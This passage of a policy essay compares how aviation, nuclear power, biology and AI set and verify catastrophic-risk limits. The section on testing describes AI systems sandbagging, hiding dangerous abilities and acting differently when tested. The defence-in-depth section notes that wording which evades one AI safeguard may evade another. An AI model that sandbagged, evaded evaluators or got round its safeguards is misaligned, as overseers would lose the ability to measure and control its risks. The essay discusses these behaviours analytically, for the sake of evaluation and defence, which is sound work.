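Clancy approached the same problem using forecasts of one danger, deadly viruses engineered by terrorists. He asked whether a charity that makes science more productive does good overall if faster science also means that terrorists could make such viruses sooner. He left AI out, largely because companies rather than universities drive its progress.

He first estimated the benefits of science for income and health. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If extinction were impossible, new scientific dangers would have to kill more than about 0.15% of people each year, or 12 million at today's population, to outweigh these benefits. The forecasts he uses, from the 2022 tournament on long-term risks, are well below that.

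Including the risk of extinction can change the result, depending on which forecasters are right. The tournament experts' answers imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, if the experts are right, faster science does more harm than good for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present human welfare. If the superforecasters are right, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for faster science to do more harm than good. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

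One of his examples resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample. A charity speeds up university research, which brings forward the discoveries needed for new bioweapons. AI companies are working at their own pace on systems that might provide a defence. The charity's success therefore lengthens the period in which attackers have the weapons but no defence is available.

### Speeding up protection first

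If people die because a danger arrives before the defence against it, society can shorten the gap by speeding up the defence or delaying the danger. Bostrom named this approach differential technological development in 2002, and he prefers it to a general halt.

Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and the defence against it in 30, and that each year in between carries a 1% risk of catastrophe.

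| What changes | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 | 10% |
| All research goes twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 5% |
| All research goes half as fast | Year 40 | Year 60 | 20 | 18% |
| Only the dangerous research goes twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 30 | 20 | 18% |
| Only the defensive research goes twice as fast | Year 20 | Year 15 | 0 | 0 |

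Speeding everything up helps here, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, but speeding up only the defence helps more. They acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research.

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful from harmful research. Clancy quotes his 1955 essay on surviving technology: "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann expected any such separation to break down within about a decade. Clancy replies that a few years' lead could now be very valuable, particularly if advanced AI arrives soon.

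*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) finds that it is hard even to identify which technologies are protective. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to attack because it no longer fears retaliation. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might limit global warming, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon. In 2002 Bostrom suggested building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, early so that it could help defend against tiny self-replicating machines, but few people worried about AI risk would now call that a safety measure.

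Nielsen thinks the idea works reasonably well for current technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, but becomes unreliable over longer periods. He recommends that independent evaluators with different backgrounds keep reassessing which work is protective. He also thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans merely because people can get round them. Most people are better off with a lock, for example, even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

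Jason Crawford, who founded The Roots of Progress, accepts that people can steer technology but complains that they discuss it too abstractly. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, a debate with the editor Clara Collier, he warns that without detailed plans for particular fields, such discussion turns into general calls to slow down or stop. Collier responds by citing the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work, which includes securing machines that make DNA, monitoring wastewater for new viruses, and using ultraviolet light to kill germs in the air. Most of this work requires inventing or building something, and very little of it involves regulation.

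Crawford counts safety as one dimension of progress, alongside speed, cost and power. Testing a new drug delays its sale, but better testing is part of what has made medicine better. An invention can also improve several dimensions at once. Electric light was brighter and more convenient than gas, and it started fewer fires.

When people do have to choose between safety and speed, Crawford prefers narrow or temporary restrictions. He would ban experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, because he thinks their benefits are small and their risks large. His example of a temporary restriction is the pause that genetic engineers agreed to before their 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. They stopped certain experiments for about eight months while they worked out how to do them safely, and most of the research then resumed under new rules.

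## How much risk to accept, measured on one scale

No laboratory or reactor can be perfectly safe, so whoever writes its safety rules has to decide how much risk to accept. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power publish numbers for this, and people who worry about catastrophes often quote them as models for biology and AI. The numbers are harder to compare than they look because they limit different harms, to different people, over different units of activity. Some also limit much less than most readers assume.

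### What the familiar numbers limit

Aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight-hour sounds like a limit on crashes. In FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, it applies separately to each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning one particular failure of an aircraft's systems that would kill at least two people and usually destroy the aircraft. The guidance also explains where the number came from. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde reckoned that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore allowed all such faults together one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that it had no more than 100 possible catastrophic faults and gave each an equal share:

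1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per flight-hour

The FAA warns that the result is not a goal for the accident rate. It leaves out the probability of pilot error, which the agency does not think anyone can usefully calculate. The calculation is also not enough by itself. With narrow exceptions, manufacturers must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems, and they cannot rely on a low calculated probability if experience shows that the fault can happen.

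Britain's nuclear limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 a year come from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. In 1986 its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The agency did so in 1988, and the current guidelines derive from its revised version, HSE (1992). *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, defines both figures as one person's yearly risk of death. For a member of the public, a risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable. Below 1 in 1,000,000, inspectors stop asking for improvements. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

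People often misread these figures as limits on accidents. For example, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives them as risks "per plant-year". The difference matters because a remote plant could have frequent accidents without exposing any one person to much risk. ONR has separate levels of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year for each site for an accident that kills 100 or more people, counting later deaths from cancer.

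The American figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year is a limit on serious damage to a reactor's core, but the staff of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC (1997), described it as a subsidiary objective. Under the main goals, set in 1986, a plant should raise the risk of dying from an accident or cancer by no more than 0.1% for people who live nearby. Engineers find core damage much easier to calculate. In 1996 the NRC's advisers recommended making it a fundamental goal, but the NRC rejected this in 2000. Core damage does not always harm the public, since a strong containment building can hold in most of the radioactive material, as it did at Three Mile Island. For a large release of that material, the NRC proposed studying a much lower limit of 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year.

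Biology has no equivalent number. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, which rank precautions but don't measure how likely a germ is to escape when staff follow them. At level 1, staff wash their hands and wear gloves where needed. At level 4, they work in airtight suits or sealed cabinets, and the building filters the air it releases. The level depends on how dangerous the germ is and whether doctors can treat it.

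### From one reactor to all of them

A limit on one reactor can sound safer than it is, because there are many reactors. If each of the world's 441 power reactors had a core-damage rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total would be

441 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 a year

or one damaged core about every 23 years. The actual record is worse. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, which is 1 in 4,000. Newer and upgraded plants should do better, and Japanese utilities now calculate rates of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 for the reactors they are running. However, one tsunami destroyed three of those five cores. Multiplying by the number of reactors gives the right average, but it hides the chance of several accidents on the same day.

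| Published figure | What it limits | Worldwide total if everything just meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour | One kind of catastrophic fault in an aircraft's systems | 10 crashes a year, with 100 kinds of fault and 100 million flight-hours |
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Serious damage to a reactor's core | One every 23 years, with 441 reactors |
| 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | A large release of radioactive material | One every 2,300 years, with 441 reactors |
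| 1 in 100,000 per site each year | An accident that kills 100 or more people | One every 500 years, with 200 sites |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | One person's risk of death | Depends on how many people bear the risk |

If aviation's figure were a limit on crashes, we would expect these faults to cause one crash a decade, a hundredth of the total in the table. Airlines have far fewer than ten such crashes a year, which suggests that most faults cause crashes much less often than the limit allows, or that aircraft have fewer such faults than the British officials assumed.

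Limits on individual risk would allow a strangely high risk of extinction, because each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills everyone is the same as the chance that it happens. An extinction risk just under 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1% a century, would meet Britain's limit for a member of the public. Limits on large accidents are far stricter. Suppose regulators lowered the 1 in 100,000 limit in proportion to the number of deaths, so that an accident killing 1,000 people had to be ten times rarer than one killing 100. The risk of extinction would then have to be below 1 in 8 trillion a year.

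Neither result is a sensible target alone. The individual limit is the same whether one person dies or eight billion do, and no human activity could meet the other limit. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk, thought democracies weigh both kinds of risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use his work to argue that the balance is a political choice, which engineers can inform but have no authority to make.

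### The dispute over radiation doses

Even a well-chosen limit depends on a theory of how much harm an exposure does. Nuclear regulators mostly use the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is completely safe. It puts the chance of a fatal cancer at roughly 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. The US limit for the public is 1 millisievert (a thousandth of a sievert) a year, which means a risk of about 1 in 20,000 for each year of exposure. Britain's limit for workers is 20 millisieverts, or a risk of 1 in 1,000, which matches ONR's upper limit on their risk. The US limit for workers is 50 millisieverts, or a risk of 1 in 400.

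The United States is now reconsidering this approach. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the NRC to review the linear model and the rule that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limits, and to issue final rules by November 2026. In July 2025, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, recommended keeping the limit for workers, dropping the requirement to go lower, and raising the limit for the public to 5 millisieverts.

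Critics of the linear model point out that cells repair some radiation damage, and that people in places with high natural radiation do not clearly get more cancer. But small effects are hard to detect in those populations. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from cancer rose with dose, even among workers whose total exposure was low. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the model. The evidence favours caution about low doses, although it is weakest for the very small doses most people would receive after an accident.

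Those tiny doses can determine how many deaths an accident is predicted to cause. If 10 million people each received 0.2 millisieverts, the linear model would predict 100 deaths, enough to bring the accident under ONR's stricter limits. If such doses are harmless, nobody would die from them. Changing the model could make reactors much cheaper to build and run, but it would hardly affect the chance of a global catastrophe, because reactor accidents cannot cause one under either model.

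### Dividing up one global limit

Regulators have mostly started from a single aircraft, plant or person. A limit meant to protect civilisation has to start from the total and work down. Suppose that governments agreed to keep the chance of a global catastrophe, here an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, to 1% a century. Spread evenly over the years and then shared between biology, energy and AI, that gives

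- 1% a century ≈ 1 in 10,000 a year for all fields
- a third of that ≈ 1 in 30,000 a year for biology
- a thousandth of that, for each of 1,000 laboratories ≈ 3 in 100 million a year

The world is probably far over such a limit already. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe this large by 2100, or about 12 in 10,000 a year. The risk from nuclear war alone was about five times the limit. Safety inspectors can do little about nuclear war, so a limit on total risk would either leave no room for any risk from biology and AI or have to exclude war.

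The allowance for each laboratory is also far below some estimates of present risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that research on more transmissible influenza has a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance per laboratory per year of starting a pandemic. Even if only one such pandemic in ten killed a tenth of humanity, the risk would be 300 to 3,000 times the allowance. Fouchier estimates less than one pandemic in 33 billion years, which would put the risk from the same kind of laboratory about 10,000 times below the allowance. The allowance cannot settle this disagreement, but whether such a laboratory meets it depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

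Equal shares would waste much of the allowance. Most laboratories handle nothing that could start a pandemic, and ordinary reactors would need almost none of energy's third. If only 50 laboratories did dangerous work, each could be allowed 20 times as much risk without changing biology's total. The regulator would then have to know how many such laboratories there were and reduce each one's share when another opened. British aviation officials avoided this problem by assuming a fixed number of faults in each aircraft. They also didn't need to limit the number of aircraft, because no crash could threaten everyone.

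AI has fewer units to share the risk. If developers released 20 of the most capable models a year, each could carry a risk of about 1 in 600,000. But developers use similar methods and sometimes the same data, so one undiscovered flaw could appear in several models. Dividing the total also does nothing about attackers, who have no licence that a regulator could revoke, so part of each field's allowance would have to cover the risk they pose.

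### What testing can confirm

A regulator could write a limit of 3 in 100 million into law, but could not check it by waiting for accidents. As with meltdowns, it takes about 30,000 years without an accident to be 95% confident that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. Those years can be added up across hundreds of reactors, but a global catastrophe can be observed in only one world. Confirming the laboratories' limit would take about 90 million accident-free laboratory-years, or 90,000 years with all 1,000 laboratories operating.

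Regulators can measure smaller failures much faster. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that about 0.2% of laboratories, or 1 in 500, have an infection each year. Confirming that the rate is no higher would take 1,500 laboratory-years without an infection, which 1,000 laboratories could provide in 18 months. But at that infection rate, keeping the risk of a global catastrophe to 3 in 100 million requires that no more than about one infection in 60,000 lead to one. No one can test that assumption, and it accounts for most of the claimed safety.

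Engineers usually estimate very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones they can measure, such as the failure rates of several barriers. The result is far too low if one cause, such as a fire, can disable all the barriers at once. The FAA therefore wants separate studies of whether equipment installed close together, or serviced the same way, could fail at the same time.

Testing AI has the added problem that the system may change its behavior because it is being tested. A million trials without a dangerous action would normally give 95% confidence that such actions happen fewer than three times in a million, but only if the trials resemble real use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that advanced systems might hide dangerous abilities during evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model can distinguish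 tests from real use, even a billion trials may provide little evidence of how it will behave in real use.

### Errors in the calculation itself

When testing cannot confirm a risk, the remaining evidence is an argument that the risk is small, and the argument may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, gives the full probability as

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

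Most risk assessments, including Fouchier's, report only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that he was wrong to treat his safeguards as independent, and that in this case the risk of a global catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a year, the bottom of the range above. The second half of the formula then gives 1 in 10 million a year. That is about three times a laboratory's allowance and tens of thousands of times the risk that his own calculation implies. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that his reasoning is wrong, so his exact figure for the safeguards hardly matters.

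Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg conclude that an estimated probability such as one in a billion means little unless the argument behind it is almost as unlikely to be flawed. A second argument based on different evidence makes the estimate more reliable, but more decimal places do not. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

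The best-known attempt to set a limit on the risk of ending the world came from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation in which Arthur Compton, who had led part of the project, said he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million (quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*). With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

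Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability, saying that ignition was "simply impossible". Compton never disputed Buck's report in the three years before he died, so he may well have had a threshold in mind, but the report is one person's memory of a conversation. Bethe was right about the physics, but his certainty is harder to defend because the calculation could have contained a mistake, as the one for the Castle Bravo bomb later did.

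Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when newspapers reported fears that a new collider at Brookhaven might destroy the planet. A team at the European laboratory CERN put the risk from one exotic form of matter below 2 in 100 million, and called that bound "safe and stringent". The physicist Adrian Kent replied that a risk that large would mean 120 expected deaths over the collider's life, and that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. He used the standards for radiation to derive a limit of 1 in a quadrillion a year. His criticism was fair, but the CERN figure was an upper bound, so the true risk could have been far lower, or zero.

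The table lists several suggested limits on extinction risk, all on one scale. The last column multiplies each limit by today's population of about eight billion.

| Who suggested it | Largest acceptable risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, for a collider | 1 in a quadrillion a year | Less than 0.00001 a year |
| The CERN team, for a collider | 2 in 100 million | 160 |
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
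| The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for AI that answers humanity's greatest questions | Perhaps 2% | 160 million |
| Jones's model, for AI that brings 10% growth, with γ at 2 | 4.9% | 390 million |

Some of the gap comes from differences in the expected benefits. Compton feared a Nazi victory and Jones's figure assumes enormous wealth, while a collider offers only knowledge. But the suggested limits differ by a factor of tens of trillions, which is too much for the benefits to explain. Kent treated a small risk to everyone as a number of deaths for which someone is responsible, while Jones treated it as a gamble that each person would accept in their own interest. Kent also recommended setting the limit well before an experiment, with the help of experts who have no stake in it. This advice applies whatever limit people prefer, because scientists who are ready to switch on a machine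 will find it hard to conclude that the risk is too high.

A one-off risk can look trivial when it is averaged over a year. Compton's threshold of three in a million, for example, equals the risk that a world accepting 1% a century would run every 11 days. ONR tells inspectors not to accept such averaging as the only justification for a short period of high risk. Otherwise, an operator could justify almost any risk that was over quickly.

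### Losses that bankruptcy cuts off

A company that set its own risk limit would usually set it too high for everyone else, even if it calculated the risk correctly, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion makes $200 million a year from a product that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
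| Expected loss each year | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Expected saving each year from halving the risk | $500 million | $5 million |

Selling the product is worthwhile for the firm, but not for society unless customers gain at least another $800 million a year from it. If halving the risk cost $100 million a year, society would gain five times that amount, but the firm would lose $95 million. Economists call a firm in this position judgment-proof, because a court cannot collect more than the firm has.

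*The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, applies a broader version of this argument to AI and biotechnology. Firms and governments capture much of the gain from a new technology but bear only a fraction of the harm if it goes wrong, partly because many of the victims would be in other countries or not yet born. The threat of a lawsuit can't help prevent an extinction, because no courts or claimants would be left afterward.

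This has happened in the nuclear industry under strict liability laws. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima plant liable for the damage without limit. The bill passed 20 trillion yen, far more than the owner could pay, and the state took control of the company in 2012. US law has capped the nuclear industry's liability since 1957.

Inventors also usually capture only a small share of the benefit they create, because competitors copy them and prices fall. A firm that ignored most of the harm and most of the benefit might therefore happen to make roughly the right decision about whether to sell a product. But it would still spend too little on safety, because it pays the whole cost of each precaution and keeps only a small part of the saving. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate accidents, but insurers can go bankrupt too. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts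 add extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. Firms would then pay for the risk while they can still afford to, but only if smaller accidents happen first.

### Capability thresholds in AI

AI companies have mostly avoided stating how much risk they accept. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without further precautions. They could define these thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways, and most chose abilities. A model typically reaches a threshold if it could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If tests suggest that a model has reached the threshold, the company must add safeguards before going further.

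Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scoring involved judgement and covered what companies had written rather than what they did. But the frameworks are the main public statement of how much risk these companies will accept, and an outsider could not work out a probability from them.

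A model's ability is only one part of the risk it poses. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If one person a year makes an attempt, the model adds about 0.009 percentage points to the yearly risk. If 100 people do, it adds about 0.9 percentage points. The model has the same ability and crosses the same threshold in both cases. Safeguards and the world's defences also affect the risk without changing any test score.

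Some companies instead measure marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the existing danger. This makes sense for a single release, since refusing to publish what everyone can already find achieves little. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies compare their models with different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models, so total risk can climb without anyone breaking a rule. If each of 20 releases added 10% to the risk left by the one before, the final risk would be almost seven times the initial risk (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7).

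A numerical limit would show this kind of drift. It would also let people compare the risks of AI with those of biology, and make companies explain how a dangerous ability would lead to deaths. Stelling and colleagues add that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot examine it.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. A company that wanted to release a model could choose assumptions that put the model under the limit. Using numbers also draws attention towards harms that people can count. Raman and colleagues want thresholds to also cover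 discrimination and damage to democratic norms, which are hard to express as a yearly probability.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and sympathetic safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable harm that belong to elected governments, and have used talk of an arms race to justify looser standards. In Britain, by contrast, a regulator published the nuclear limits after a long public inquiry. But public control would not improve the risk estimates, and a legislature could set a limit just as impossible to verify as a company's.

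As a compromise, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler and colleagues, recommends using a numerical risk limit to set thresholds for a model's abilities. A company would start with the largest probability of a given harm that it may impose, work out roughly which abilities could push the risk above that limit, and base its decisions mainly on tests for those abilities. If new evidence suggested more attackers or weaker safeguards, the permitted level of ability would fall.

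This is close to how older industries use their numbers. The FAA treats one in a billion as an aid to engineering judgement. ONR says that its risk levels have no legal status of their own, and the NRC does not use its safety goals to decide individual licences. These regulators mostly avoid using numbers as pass-or-fail tests. The usual argument against numerical limits for AI, that nobody could calculate a model's risk precisely enough to pass or fail it, applies only to that use. AI regulators would still have a harder job, because aviation's numbers are supported by decades of flights. For the most capable models, a probability would be more a statement of what the developer has to argue than something an inspector could measure.

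## What a safety standard for biology, energy and AI would have to require

A safety standard would have to turn a limit on risk into duties that an inspector could check, because the limit alone doesn't specify what a laboratory, power company or AI developer must do to stay below it. The standard would also have to specify who has those duties, because most people who work in biology, energy and AI could not cause a global catastrophe even if they tried.

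### Which activities to include

It makes more sense for a safety standard to select activities by the worst outcome that experts find credible, and by whether anyone could reverse it, than to cover whole fields. Biology includes breweries as well as laboratories that make flu more transmissible, so a standard for the whole field would mostly regulate harmless work. Under the narrower test, mirror bacteria would need the strictest rules. Most of the energy industry would fall outside the standard, because the harm from a reactor accident stays regional. Nuclear power is relevant mainly because other fields could copy its safety methods.

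Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, sets a much lower threshold. He groups nuclear power, aviation, the riskiest biological research and frontier AI together as "security-critical" because each could kill thousands of people within months. But his examples range from a 1977 runway collision that killed 583 people to an escaped pathogen that might kill tens of millions. Meeting the same threshold is reason enough for the four fields to learn from each other's reporting systems, but a poor reason to give them equally strict rules.

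American rules on biology have moved towards sorting research by outcome. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, replaced an approach that relied on lists of pathogens. It bars federal money for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. A footnote adds mirror organisms. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson approves, arguing in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that no list could cover everything biologists might try.

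The policy's broad wording makes it hard for scientists to know what is allowed. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy will discourage all research on infectious disease. In September, 40 projects that the government had suspended in 2025 were still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

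The policy also leaves out dangerous results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. It sends borderline research to a review panel only if experts would expect a dangerous result with "non-trivial likelihood". Yet a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million people means 10,000 expected deaths, while a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100 people means ten. A standard meant to prevent catastrophes would have to set a lower likelihood threshold for more severe outcomes.

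### Defence in depth

A reactor has several barriers between its fuel and the public, including the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and the containment building. It also has systems to keep the fuel cool if normal cooling stops. American regulators require these systems to meet the single-failure criterion, which means that a safety system must still do its job after any one component fails. Several failures caused by one event count as a single failure, so a designer cannot treat two pumps as backups for each other if one broken cable would stop both.

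Even an occasional shared cause can cancel much of the benefit of a spare. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start one time in 100, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that would stop any pump of the same kind. The chance that both fail is about

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or 1 in 900, instead of the 1 in 10,000 that independent pumps would give. A third identical pump improves this only to 1 in 1,000. A third pump of a different design, which the shared cause could not affect, improves it to about 1 in 90,000.

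At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators at once. One air-cooled generator on higher ground kept running and saved two reactors.

Biology also has layers of protection, but no general single-failure test. Even in the strictest laboratories, an infected worker who feels well can carry a germ out despite the suits and air filters. Such a test would require laboratories to show what would still contain the germ if any one layer failed, including the layer that relies on staff to report their own symptoms.

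AI developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second program to block those requests, and monitor accounts for misuse. These safeguards often share a weakness. The second program may be a language model trained on similar data, so wording that gets past one could also get past the other. Developers could apply the nuclear criterion by switching off each safeguard in turn and paying outsiders to attack the remaining ones.

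### Security against deliberate misuse

Engineers can estimate how often a pump breaks, but an attacker looks for the weakest point and tries again after failing. Nuclear plants have the most demanding rules for guarding against attacks. American plants keep armed guards, and the regulator stages a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years.

In biology, the most promising time to stop an attacker is when they buy synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying it and compare each sequence against known dangers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the American rules of 5 November 2026, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units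 of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Government testers will also try to trick the suppliers. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised.

These rules do not cover private buyers. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip screening can win the orders that careful ones turn down. In June 2026, an open letter signed by researchers, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). A Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers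 generally to screen orders, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

Attackers can get around screening if even a few suppliers do not screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% screen and nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would succeed 28% of the time, and one who needed three separate orders to get through would succeed only about 2% of the time (0.28³). But an attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen would always succeed. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want companies and governments to avoid revealing which suppliers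 might let an order through.

Users may trick an AI model into helping with an attack, and thieves may copy the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and then remove its safeguards. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to protect the model and the machines that hold it. American developers mostly set their own level of security, and nobody tests every company with the equivalent of a mock attack.

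### Reporting accidents and near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Two years later the US government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, for pilots and air traffic controllers to report their mistakes. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental rule-breaking if the person reports it within ten days. This is probably the strongest example of learning from near misses, because it gives people a reason to report them.

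Ortega compared the compulsory systems in three American industries and used them to design one for AI.

| | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who investigates and changes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Includes faults that could have disabled a safety system, even if nobody needed it | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | One regulator does both |
| Aviation | Accidents and listed malfunctions, such as a fire in flight | Immediately | One agency investigates and another writes the rules |
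| Life sciences | An organism escaping containment, even if nobody falls ill | 24 hours | Inspectors can enter laboratories that hold certain dangerous organisms without warning |
| Proposed system for AI | Any event that weakens a claim in the model's safety case | 24 hours | One agency investigates and can order every relevant developer to change its procedures |

The nuclear definition is the broadest. In 2024 a plant in Connecticut had to report that a backup barrier against radiation had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that a meltdown was imminent. Reports have also led to new rules. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the regulator began a research programme that produced new fire rules in 1980. After Three Mile Island, it stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant.

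The most useful part of the AI proposal is its definition of a reportable incident. The OECD's existing definition covers any event that "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, and staff handling an emergency may not know whether it applies. Ortega would have developers write down, before releasing a model, why it does not threaten national security, for example because its safeguards resist attempts to get around them. If a criminal then got around the safeguards and used the model to trick an electricity company's employees into giving up access, the claim would have failed and the developer would have to report the incident.

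A developer could avoid reports by making as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that a government agency could check the document beforehand and require some broad claims. His proposal starts at public release, although he notes that developers could write such documents earlier. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a company's own testing, so a system limited to released models would not have covered it. Ortega also compares what the rules require, which is weaker evidence than measuring how many accidents they prevent.

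AI developers now have some legal duties to report, but their deadlines are mostly longer than the 24 hours set by the July policy on biological research. California has required large developers since January 2026 to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with its AI law, allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. Under the biology policy, a scientist whose work may have crossed into the banned category must stop immediately and report it within the 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such a result can cost up to five years of federal funding. That penalty encourages honest reporting only if scientists who report can expect better treatment than those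 who don't.

### Independent review with the power to stop work

A safety case is an operator's argument that an activity is safe, which someone else then checks for flaws. Britain adopted the method for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The strongest version is in Britain's nuclear industry, where an operator needs a licence before building, must produce a safety case for each stage of a plant's life, and cannot pass certain stages until the regulator agrees.

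People can also write a safety case without seriously examining whether the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. It had a safety case, but an official review found that the document was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long.

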